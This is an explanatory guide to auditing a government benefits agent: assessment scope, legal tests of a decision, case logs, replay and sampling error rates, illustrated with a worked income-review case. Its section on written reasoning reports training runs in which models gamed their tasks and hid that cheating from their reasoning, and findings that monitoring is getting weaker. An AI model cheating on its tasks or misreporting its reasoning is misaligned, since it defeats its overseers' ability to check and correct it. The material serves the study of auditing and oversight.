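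The question about full or partial automation is the hardest to answer, because the form allows only one choice and the agent does both. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" as an example of an administrative decision. Opening an income review may well count as such a decision. If so, the agent makes a fully automated decision at step 1, long before an official sees the file. A department can explain this in the free-text answer about the system's role, and an auditor should look for the explanation there.

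### Do these tools assume a single decision?

Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that existing governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI, were developed for systems with identifiable decision points and decision-makers. An agent spreads a decision over many smaller choices, so there may be no single point to assess. Solozobov compares four kinds of system by whether they can supply six kinds of evidence needed to reconstruct a decision. Fixed-rule systems can supply five, and agents none. These scores come from analysing how such systems are built, not from testing working agents, so they are better evidence for the argument about design than for what an auditor will find in a particular agency.

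Canada's form gives the claim some support. It has many questions about the impact of "the decision", but only one set of boxes to tick, even for a department whose process has eight important steps. However, the decision and impact areas together carry only 60 of the 169 risk points, or 36%. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the data.

The rules behind the form cover more than the form does. Canada's scope guide includes systems that make an intermediate decision, or one in a series that contributes to the final decision, even when an officer makes the final decision. It also includes pilots that affect real clients. Data matching is expressly in scope, so step 2 is covered. The mitigation questions cover whether the audit trail (discussed in the next section) identifies all key decision points and whether the department logs when staff override the system. They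 also cover monitoring for changes in performance, and the directive itself requires departments to monitor outcomes. The directive therefore does not limit a Canadian department to assessing only step 7.

Gaps remain because the guide excludes automated calculations and simple clerical tasks. That exclusion is reasonable for the calculator at step 5, but an agency could also apply it to step 4, since dividing $13,000 by 26 is a calculation. But deciding to divide it, when the employer has the date the job ended, involves judgment about evidence. The directive also does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of that agency's founding law, so a similar agent there would not need the assessment.

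The EU assessment starts from the agency's processes, so it need not be limited to a final decision. The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the Omnibus obliges the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. In the United States, monitoring is a separate duty on agencies. These instruments therefore cover some of what happens after launch, but they leave agencies to work out which steps matter, and an agency can comply with a short description that omits most of them.

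Deciding which updates need a new assessment is harder for agents than for older systems. Canada's guide requires one when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to different people or uses it for another service. It exempts routine maintenance and retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works. These categories are sensible, but an agency can change an agent's behaviour without doing anything that looks like an upgrade. One new sentence in its instructions, such as "accept a match on name and date of birth", could lead the agent to add strangers' wages to people's files, yet whoever edits the instructions may regard the change as maintenance.

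Public registers have a similar weakness. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, which was published in November 2025 and covers 42 departments and agencies. It found that the register describes the technology but obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run it. The study did not inspect the systems, so it does not show that departments lack human oversight, only that readers can learn little about it from the register.

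Das and colleagues also found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, but this should not reassure an auditor. A register could list the income-review agent as an internal tool because officials would be its main users, even though it sends letters to claimants and takes money from their benefits.

### When a step counts as a decision in law

Whether a person can challenge a step often depends on whether it legally counts as a decision. Courts have differed on which steps count.

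The EU's Court of Justice considered the question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting whether a customer would repay, and the bank refused the customer a loan. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in people's protection, because the credit agency would have made no decision and the bank could not explain the score.

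This reasoning fits the debt that the income-review agent proposes at step 7. If officials nearly always adopt the proposal, it can still be an automated decision even though they sign it. The judgment is less helpful for step 3, where the agent failed to request the end date. It concerned one score passed from one organisation to another, and the court did not have to decide how far back to go in a chain of steps within a single agency. The agent's failure also produced nothing that an official could rely on or reject.

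Auditors can gather evidence of how heavily officials rely on the agent. Suppose officials approve 990 out of 1,000 proposed debts and spend less than a minute on each. The approval rate alone proves little, since the proposals may be good. But nobody can check an employer's record in under a minute, and auditors should be able to confirm from the access logs whether anyone opened it.

Australia's Full Federal Court took a narrower view in Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018). A tax officer entered information into a computer system, which generated a letter telling Pintarich that a lump sum of about $839,000 would settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid it, and the tax office then demanded more interest. The judges held, by two to one, that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision normally required someone to reach a conclusion by a mental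 process and the officer had not done so on this point. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

If a court applied the majority's reasoning to an agent, a letter that no official had considered might not count as a decision, even if the recipient acted on it. The ruling does not settle every case, because some statutes, including Australian social security law, treat a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. Auditors therefore need to check the statute that governs the benefit before concluding that a step has no legal effect.

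The legal test works best as a minimum for an audit's scope. Any step that the law treats as a decision belongs in the audit, but other steps can do just as much damage. Ruiz would have received the same impossible request for payslips whether or not a court would call it a decision.

### Australia's plans for new law

Australia may change these rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended reform in 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a legal framework for automated decisions in late 2024. The federal government, led by the Attorney-General, is now moving to regulate such decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. There is also a private member's bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, but such bills seldom become law in Australia without government support.

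How any new law defines a decision will matter more for AI agents than most of its other provisions. If the definition covers only final determinations, an agency could comply at step 7 and leave the first six steps unchanged. If it also covers actions that lead to a determination, people might be able to challenge an unreasonable request for evidence before it leads to a debt. Until a new law takes effect, auditors should judge each case by the law in force when the agency handled it.

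### A scope statement for the income-review agent

A step belongs in the audit if doing it differently could change a person's outcome, costs or waiting time. All eight steps in the example meet this test, even opening a case that ends without a debt.

The test also applies to things the agent did not do, such as asking when Ruiz's job ended. The scope should therefore cover the evidence and tools that were available as well as those the agent used. For the income-review agent, the statement could read:

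- The audit covers each case from the comparison of records that selects it to the last repayment, refund or appeal. It includes all eight steps, every search, calculation and message within them, and any evidence that the agent could have obtained but did not.
- It covers the staff who write the agent's instructions, approve debts, answer calls and deal with objections. It also covers the supplier of the language model, the tax office and employers that provide earnings data, and the matching, calculation, letter and payment systems.
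- It covers the people in the 100,000 cases that the agent opens each year, including those who never reply and those whose cases end without a debt. It also covers people whose records the agent compares without opening a case, and anyone whose wages it assigns to somebody else.
- The agency will tell the auditors before it changes the model, the instructions, a tool, a data source, the threshold for opening a case, the deadline for replies, the benefit rules, the group of people under review or the point at which an official must approve. The audit reopens for every step that the change could affect.

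The agency will need its supplier's cooperation to keep the last of these promises, because the supplier may update the model on its own schedule. The earlier version of Canada's directive required departments to obtain every released version of a supplier's software and to keep the right to test it, including for audits. An agency that buys access to a model over the internet may not be able to get a copy, but its contract can require advance notice of changes and access for testing.

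When auditors reopen an audit, they may only need to recheck the steps affected by the change. For example, if the agency cuts the deadline for replies from 14 days to 7, they need to recheck steps 6 to 8, because more people will miss the deadline and the agent treats silence as agreement. They don't need to recheck the record matching.

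## Recording a case so that it can be checked later

Auditors often see a case months after the agent has closed it. By then the employer may have amended its records, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the official who approved the debt may not remember it. Auditors then depend on what the agency stored while the case was running, so the agency has to decide before launch what to store.

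### What to store for each step

The record has to show what actually happened. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls this essential because daily practice tends to differ from the manuals and specifications. It matters even more for an agent because nobody fixes the sequence of its steps beforehand. The table lists the minimum to record for each step.

| Item | What to store | What it would show in Elena Ruiz's case |
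|---|---|---|
| Time and order | When the step began and ended, and which step led to it | How long the official spent on the approval |
| Actor | The agent or the named official | No official took part before step 7 |
| Versions | The model, its settings, the instructions and the tools | Whether anyone had recently changed the instructions |
| Records retrieved | An exact copy of what came back, with its source | An annual total with no end date |
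| Tool inputs and outputs | The request as sent and the response as received | The agent asked the employer's system for one field |
| Rule applied | The rule's number and version | The matching rule required a tax number |
| Messages | Full text, language, address, proof of delivery and any reply | An English letter to someone who had asked for Spanish |
| Human edits and approvals | What the person saw, opened, changed and decided | The official approved the debt from a summary |

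The agent and each official need separate accounts, because a log in which they share one cannot show who did what.

The log should also cover things that did not happen. The income-review agent treats silence as agreement, so the log should show when Ruiz's deadline passed and whether the post office returned the letter. It should also include actions that the agency's other software blocked. An article in CDO Magazine recommends putting a layer of fixed rules between the agent and the official record to reject any proposal that breaks the law or the agency's policy. Logging the rejected proposals would help auditors, since a run of similar ones suggests that the agent is getting a rule wrong.

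### A log entry for step 4

This is how the agency might record the moment when the agent spread Ruiz's wages over the year.

```
Case:              IR-20417
Step:              4, assign earnings to fortnights
Previous step:     3, retrieve earnings
Time:              19 August, 10:32:07 to 10:32:09
Actor:             income-review agent
Model:             version 3.2, standard settings
Instructions:      version 41
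Evidence used:     employer record E-8213, annual total $13,000
                   (copy stored 19 August, 10:31:52)
Tool:              earnings table, version 6
Tool input:        26 fortnights, $500 each
Tool output:       26 rows saved
Rule cited:        12, count earnings in the fortnight earned
Written reasoning: "The employer reports $13,000 for the year.
                   I will spread this evenly over 26 fortnights."
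Messages:          none
Human edits:       none
Human approval:    none
```

| Audit question | What the entry shows |
|---|---|
| Did the agent average the earnings? | Yes, it turned one total into 26 equal amounts |
| What evidence did it use? | Only the annual total |
| Did an official check the figures at this step? | No |
| Did the agent follow the rule it cited? | It had no evidence of when Ruiz earned the money, so it could not have applied the rule properly |
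| Did Ruiz work all year? | The entry cannot settle this |
| Could the agent have obtained the end date? | The entry cannot settle this; auditors need the list of fields in the employer's system |
| Why did the agent average? | The written reasoning describes the action but does not explain it |
| Would it do the same again? | One run cannot settle this |

Solozobov describes the main limit, which is that a log accurately records what the system saw, and that may differ from what it should have seen. Even if every field in the entry is accurate, Ruiz may owe nothing, and somebody has to ask her or the employer to find out.

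Auditors can also use the entry to find everyone else whose wages the agent may have averaged, by searching all 100,000 cases for a single total followed by 26 equal amounts. Officials corrected Robodebt debts one at a time, but with a search like this, one successful complaint could lead auditors to other people whose cases they should check.

### What replay requires

Replay means running a recorded case again from a chosen step with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Auditors use it to find the cause of a wrong result, but it works only if the agency has kept the material needed to rerun the case.

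First, the agency needs frozen copies of the data as the agent saw it. If the employer has since corrected its record, a rerun that consults the live system will test a different case. The agency may also need to store more than the agent retrieved. For example, if auditors add an instruction to check when each job ended, the agent will request the end date. If the stored copy contains only the annual total, the replay will stop there, so the agency would have needed a copy of the whole employer record. Any replay that changes the letter at step 6 still has to assume what Ruiz would have answered, because no record contains her reply to the changed letter.

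An exact replay also requires the model, settings, instructions and tools that were in use at the time. If the supplier has retired the model, an exact replay may be impossible, and running the case on the model's successor shows only what the successor would do. The original log is still evidence of what happened, whether or not the case can be replayed.

Finally, auditors have to run the case many times, because a language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random. Turning down this randomness reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Suppose the agent averages wages in 30% of runs on files like Ruiz's. A single replay would have a 70% chance of missing the problem, while ten independent runs would have only about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of all missing it.

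Estimating how often the problem occurs takes more runs than detecting it. If the agent averages in 6 of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54% (a 95% confidence interval). With 30 of 100 runs, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%.

Solozobov points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate. If the agent entered $500 in all 100 runs, auditors would know that it behaved consistently, but they would still need the benefit rules and the end date to see that the entry was wrong.

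### Records about the system

A case log cannot show who wrote version 41 of the instructions or whether anyone tested it on people who had changed jobs. Cobbe and colleagues therefore extend record-keeping to the whole life of a system. They call a process "reviewable" if its records let others assess both the process itself and the individual decisions it produces.

The framework has four stages. Commissioning covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and procurement. Model building runs from data collection to testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and the consequences of decisions. Investigation covers audits and the disclosure of records. At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to explain themselves, and to whom, then chooses records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people receiving the explanation.

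The approach comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than its merits. For instance, an official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can apply that test to step 4 without knowing how a language model works, because the date a job ended is plainly relevant to when someone earned their wages.

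The framework dates from 2021 and concerns machine-learning models that make or inform a decision. It does not prescribe a log format, and an agency would have to add the details of an agent's steps. But it does cover organisational choices, which more detailed logging would still miss. People often fail to record these choices because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will need the record.

*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is newer guidance, written for agents, from the Urban Institute, a US research organisation. It makes "Create an Accessible Audit Trail" one of four principles for state and local agencies. Accessibility is a useful standard because an appeals officer can do little with a log that only an engineer can read. For small teams that may not meet every goal, the playbook recommends starting with whatever matters most for their agent's risks, documenting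 what they cannot address and why, and planning to close the gaps. Auditors should ask for that document early, since it would show where the records are likely to be incomplete.

### Legal duties and technical conventions

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition. For a benefits agent, the supplier and the agency must work out which events matter, and they could satisfy the Act's general wording by recording much less than the entry above does.

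Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the agency to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Like the Act's impact assessment, these duties apply to benefits systems from December 2027.

Six months is too short a time to keep the log of a debt case. Ruiz's repayments last 30 fortnights, or almost 14 months. If the agency deleted her log six months after recovery began, she would have repaid about $845 of the $1,950 and could no longer find out how the agent had calculated the rest. A better rule would be to keep the log until the last repayment, refund or appeal, and then until the time limit for a legal challenge has passed.

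Engineers already have conventions for recording an agent's work. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, represents a job as a "trace" made up of "spans". Each span is one operation, such as a call to a model or tool, with its start and end times and a link to the operation that triggered it. The standard also defines common names for details such as the model and the tool, so the same software can more easily read logs from different suppliers.

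These conventions mainly help engineers find faults and control costs. They make recording prompt text and tool-call contents optional, because both may be sensitive. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces. An agency could therefore follow the conventions and have no record of the $13,000, the 26 equal amounts or the letter to Ruiz. It needs to turn on content recording, keep the traces of every case and add its own fields for the legal rule and the official's approval.

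Auditors also need to know that nobody has altered the log. *Agentic AI and Public Records* (Dale, 2026), a paper from the software company Docusign, advises agencies to protect agents' logs as securely as the primary records. One method is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry changes its code and every later one, so auditors can detect the change by recalculating the codes and comparing the latest with a copy held outside the agency. This method can't detect an entry that was wrong when it was first recorded.

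### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the sample entry includes two sentences of it. This reasoning is also text that the model generated, and it can leave out or misdescribe what led to the result, so it is not a reliable explanation of the action.

This happened in a small Google training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for cheating on tasks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety for that model, and a longer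 safety report gives the details. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage about the training run.

Someone who relied on the reasoning would therefore have missed about 11 of every 100 instances of cheating at first and about 36 later, while the reasoning appeared to improve. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, cheating was mentioned in the reasoning about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

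Misleading reasoning can also arise without such a penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to cheat during training. When training included a common term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the models cheated while their reasoning described solving the problem properly.

Both results come from training experiments on very different work, so they do not show how often a benefits agent would misreport its reasons. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that many of the properties that help people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

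Auditors should still read the reasoning, because it can suggest what to check. If the agent wrote that the employer had no end date on file, auditors can compare that claim with the employer's record and with the request the agent sent. They should also ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. But an agency should not defend a debt by pointing to a sensible explanation in the log.

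### Privacy, suppliers and old systems

A full log duplicates a person's file, and sometimes a stranger's, if the agent matched the wrong record. Data protection law in the EU and elsewhere limits agencies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. But replay works best with the whole employer record, including fields that the agent never requested.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could reveal a great deal about vulnerable people if they leaked, and could interest police or surveillance agencies. Storing everything can also give reviewers too much to read. Storage space is less of a problem for text. If each case produced 25 entries of 20 kilobytes, the 100,000 cases would need about 50 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

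Solozobov's scheme allows for lightweight, sampled and full records. Sampling would reduce the amount of personal data, but it doesn't suit casework, because anyone who appeals needs the record of their own case. Keeping full records only for cases that end in a debt would prevent auditors from finding people the agent had wrongly cleared.

It is better to keep the log separate from the evidence. The log can hold the times, versions, rules and references, while the copies of payslips and employer records sit in a more restricted store that tracks who opens them. When the retention period ends, the agency can delete the personal data and keep the rest for statistics.

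Suppliers may refuse to disclose how a model works or which version answered a request, and some return only a summary of the model's reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an Australian could not find out how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies, because the system was a third party's intellectual property. But in the sample entry, only the model version and the written reasoning depend on the supplier. An agency that runs the program around the model can record the rest itself. Its contract should require the supplier to provide a version number for every call, as well as advance notice of changes.

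Older government systems can be harder to deal with than suppliers. Some overwrite an address or earnings figure without keeping the old one, so nobody can later tell what the agent saw. The agency can have the agent's program save each response it receives from these systems, but that will not record what officials do inside them. If the official approves Ruiz's debt on an old payments screen, the only trace may be a user name and a date.

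### Do agents leave fuller records than caseworkers?

Supporters of agents can argue that an agent leaves a better record than a person. A caseworker who phones the café might write "employer confirms $13,000" and never note that they forgot to ask when the job ended. The agent's log contains the exact request, so an auditor can see the omission. Auditors can also search thousands of such logs at once and rerun a case under different instructions, which they can't do with a caseworker's memory.

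In Solozobov's comparison, networks of agents that delegate work to one another produce none of the six kinds of evidence without extra logging. If the agency adds the right logging, they can supply part of the evidence for two of the six, the context of a decision and its timing. Solozobov expects simpler single agents to have some of the same problems, but not necessarily all of them.

The argument is therefore right about what the agent did, as long as the agency stored a record of it, but it is much weaker on why the agent did it. A caseworker's explanation can also be incomplete or false, as officials' statements to the Ombudsman about Robodebt showed. But an inquiry can question a caseworker under oath and compare the answers with colleagues' accounts and old emails. If it asks a model why it averaged Ruiz's wages, the model generates new text that may have no connection with the original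 run.

The fuller record also ends when a person takes over from the agent. In Ruiz's case, the agency could have a precise record of the agent's request to the employer and almost nothing about the official who approved the result. Agencies that log an agent's actions in detail should also log what happens on the approval screen, including at least which documents the official opened and for how long.

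## Measuring how often the agent is wrong

Good records let auditors check any single case, but they have to check many cases to learn how often the agent is wrong. The supplier may argue that this is unnecessary because its model scores well on public benchmarks, which are sets of scored tasks that developers use to compare AI systems.

### Why public benchmarks do not settle the matter

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, January 2026) sets out six criteria that a benchmark should meet before a government agency relies on it. The tasks should depend on one another as they do in a real process, resemble real work, and come from the public sector or be subject to the same legal requirements. The results should include the cost of running the agent, fairness between groups, and a general measure such as accuracy.

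They collected 1,312 papers by keyword and used a language model to label them, after checking its labels against 54 papers they had labelled by hand. Screening left 640 papers, of which 518 tested agents. Of those, 308 used realistic tasks, 94 of these treated the tasks as a process, and eight of the 94 concerned the public sector, in fields such as courts and climate finance. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness, so no benchmark met all six criteria.

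In the papers used to check the model's labels, the model found a process in 27.3% and the human labellers in only 8.8%, so the count of 94 is probably too high. The model also labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the humans did, so it may have missed some benchmarks. The main finding should still hold, because only one of the 518 papers reported both cost and fairness, whether or not they were relevant to the public sector.

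Two newer benchmarks do concern government. *MÖVE* (2026) covers the German public sector, and *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) covers questions that citizens ask. Both test language models, and a model that answers questions well can still miss a step in a case, such as asking an employer when a job ended.

Patient advocacy is closer to casework. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get care. In one, the agent has to find out which insurer pays for a walking frame, get a prescription and order the frame, and it needs the patient's permission before it acts. Fourteen models attempted every case three times. Claude Opus 5 most often reached all the required outcomes, doing so in 81.6% of its runs.

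An agency could not apply that figure to its own agent, even if it used the same model. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. A score therefore depends heavily on the instructions the model is given. It also depends on the tools and data, and an agency's instructions, tools and data will differ from the benchmark's.

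### Consistency over repeated runs

Many published scores come from a single run of each task, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out. Researchers who repeat the runs usually report one of two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) puts pass@3 at about 97% and pass^3 at 34.3%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can pick the best of three attempts, but it is the wrong figure for a supplier to quote to a benefits agency, because a claimant gets only one attempt.

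The 34.3% is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, which assumes that all cases are equally hard. In practice they aren't. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each passed every check in 52.5% of their runs on BABA-Bench. With equally hard cases, each would have passed all three runs in about 14% of cases, but Claude Opus 5 managed 27.7% and Grok 4.6 managed 38.3%. Their failures were concentrated in the harder cases. (The gap between the two models is 13 cases against 18, which could be chance.)

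Auditors can sort cases the way *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks, by whether the agent solves them always, sometimes or never. Suppose auditors run the agent five times on each of 100 closed income reviews with known answers. It gets 80 right every time, 8 wrong every time, and the other 12 right in three runs out of five on average. Its accuracy in a single run is about 87%. The 8 consistent failures probably come from a fault in the instructions, a tool or the data, and correcting it would help everyone in the same position. The 12 inconsistent results mean that two people with identical facts can get different decisions by luck, which is hard to defend in public administration even if the average accuracy is good.

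An agent can take different steps on different runs and still reach the same result, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of trajectories and outcomes separately. For example, an agent may get a missing date from the employer in one run and demand 26 payslips from the claimant in the next. Both runs may produce the same figure, but the second requires much more work from the claimant.

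*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting such measures separately and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. An agency that sets them afterwards can choose minimums that its agent has already met.

### How step errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all eight steps right 92.3% of the time (0.99^8). About 7,700 of the 100,000 cases would contain at least one error. The last column of the table uses 25 steps, because a real record has more than eight.

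| Accuracy per step | Cases with an error, 8 steps | Cases with an error, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 800 | 2,500 |
| 99.5% | 3,900 | 11,800 |
| 99% | 7,700 | 22,200 |
| 98% | 14,900 | 39,700 |
| 95% | 33,700 | 72,300 |

Independence means that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. This assumption is doubtful, because a file with three employers and a misspelt name is difficult at several steps. A 1% error rate at each of eight steps produces 8,000 errors in 100,000 cases. Those errors would affect only 1,000 cases if they all fell in the same files, and 8,000 if no file had more than one. The figure of 7,700, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst that a 1% error rate can produce.

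But the error rate may not stay at 1%. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, warn that one flawed step early in a run can cause errors in the later ones. Auditors can account for this by measuring each step's accuracy only in cases where every earlier step was right. Multiplying those eight figures gives the exact share of error-free cases, even if the errors are not independent.

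Many process errors never affect the outcome. If Elena Ruiz had replied that the café closed in December, the agent could have corrected its averaged wages at step 7. If the agent, the claimant or an official corrected 30% of the 7,700 cases, and half of the remaining errors made no difference, about 2,700 outcomes would be wrong. These percentages are invented, and an agency would need to check real cases to find its own.

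A misread rule, by contrast, makes the agent wrong in every case of one kind. If the agent always averages the wages of the 12,000 people in the caseload who worked for part of the year, step 4 is 88% accurate overall but wrong for all 12,000. Agencies made errors like this before they had agents. In fiscal 2023, overpayments were nearly 60% of the food-benefit money Alaska paid out because of one misapplied waiver, according to *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, an analysis on a personal website.

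### How many cases to check

Auditors should draw cases at random from everything the agent has closed, including reviews that ended without a debt. The number they need is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the error rate they expect, d is the margin they can accept and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. If 91 of them turn out to be wrong, the agent's error rate is probably between 4% and 6%, which means 4,000 to 6,000 wrong cases a year. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, about 7,300.

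The size of the caseload hardly affects how many cases need to be sampled. Adjusting for a caseload of 100,000 reduces the sample to about 1,790. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, from 3,998 claims, or 0.07% of claimants according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026).

The reviews take a lot of staff time. DWP's reviewers check the file and then interview the claimant, which takes between half an hour and two hours. The department needs the equivalent of about 151 full-time staff to produce statistics based on 13,043 reviews across six benefits, or roughly 86 reviews per person per year. At that rate, 1,825 cases would take 21 people a year. Checking only the file would be quicker, but it would miss a reply that went astray or a job that the employer recorded wrongly.

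Some people will not respond to the auditors either. When someone loses a benefit because they did not engage with a review, DWP at first records the case as fraud. It then looks again at cases with little evidence and leaves some out of its main estimates as inconclusive. An audit of the income-review agent should not presume fraud at the start, because treating silence as an admission is one of the agent's mistakes. Reporting a range is better. If 91 of 1,825 cases are wrong and another 55 remain unresolved, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 8%, before allowing for sampling error.

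Auditors may find no severe errors, such as taking money from someone who owes nothing, even when the agent makes them. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 cases without a severe error, the rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 people a year if the agent handles 100,000 cases. Auditors would need about 3,000 cases without one to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

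### Strata and batches

A simple random sample may contain few of the cases that matter most. If 10,000 of the 100,000 reviews end in a debt, a sample of 1,800 will include only about 180 of those 10,000. Auditors can instead divide the caseload into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately.

| | Cases | Sampled | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a debt | 10,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
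| Ended without a debt | 90,000 | 800 | 16 | 2% |

To get the overall error rate, auditors weight each stratum's error rate by its share of the caseload: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%. Combining the two samples without weights would give 136 errors in 1,800 cases, or 7.6%, which is too high because debts are over-represented. With these strata, the margin on the error rate for debts is about 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 5 in a simple random sample of the same size, which would include only about 180 debts. The overall margin grows from 0.8 to 0.9 points.

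Auditors need to take more care when errors occur in batches, which are sets of cases that share a possible cause of error, such as an employer, an office or a version of the instructions. A random sample of the whole caseload still works. But auditors may save effort by choosing 73 batches and checking 25 cases in each, which also comes to 1,825. If the agent misread a rule throughout one batch, all 25 cases are wrong for the same reason, and the auditors learn little more from them than from one case.

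The design effect measures how much information this loses:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases checked per batch. The correlation ρ is 0 if cases in a batch are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a batch is always entirely right or entirely wrong. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 1,825 cases then give only as much information as 537 independent ones, and the margin widens from 1 percentage point to about 1.8. Auditors would have to check about 6,200 cases to bring the margin back to 1 point.

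Repeated runs of one case also form a batch, so Vasudevan and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the 47 cases instead of the 141 runs per model. Claude Opus 5 passed every check in 52.5% of runs, with a 95% interval from 41.8% to 63.1%. Treating the 141 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 44% to 61%, which is too narrow. The best model was not significantly better than the next five.

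A sample of past cases cannot guarantee the agent's error rate on future ones. If the agency changes the agent's instructions in July, the error rate measured from April to June may no longer apply.

### Scoring by people and by models

Reviewers have to decide whether each sampled case is wrong. Huo and colleagues note that this is harder for agents than for ordinary software, because several different responses can be equally acceptable. In benefit cases, the difficulty varies by step. The law determines the correct amount of a debt, but experts may disagree about whether a request for evidence was reasonable. Reviewers should work out the correct debt before they see the agent's figure. Otherwise, they may accept $1,950 as readily as the official who approved it did.

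Agencies that measure human error also check their reviewers' work. DWP sends every case with an error to a specialist for confirmation, and the National Audit Office rechecks a random selection. In the US food-benefit programme, states review about 50,000 cases a year and the federal government rechecks about half of them, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. Rechecking only the cases marked wrong would catch false alarms but not missed errors, so auditors should also recheck some of the cases marked right.

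A language model can score far more cases than people can. Ordinary software can answer some questions without a model or a person, such as whether the agent matched a tax number or acted before a deadline. BABA-Bench uses only software checks for grading, so it had to leave out 134 rules of conduct that call for judgment. A language model could assess rules like these, such as a requirement that letters be clear. It will still miss errors that the file does not reveal, and if it resembles the model inside the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

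### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Auditors can use a model's scores if they know how often it is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right cases that it passes. Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of cases. The true error rate is then

(flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7%

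In the full caseload, this would mean:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cases | 5,333 | 1,334 | 6,667 |
| Right cases | 4,667 | 88,666 | 93,333 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Nearly half of the cases the judge flags as wrong are right. This happens despite the judge's high specificity because there are 14 times as many right cases as wrong ones. An agency should therefore not reverse a decision only because the judge flagged it.

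To learn the judge's sensitivity and specificity, auditors need experts to score a large random sample of the cases the judge has scored. If the 95% specificity comes from only 300 cases that the agent got right, it has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. The true error rate would be 3.4% if the specificity were 92.5%, and 9.7% if it were 97.5%. An agency that already has 1,825 cases scored by experts can estimate the overall rate directly, without the correction. The judge is more useful for types of case that are too rare to measure from the experts' sample, but auditors must then check that it is as accurate on those cases as on the rest.

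### Right outcomes reached by a bad process

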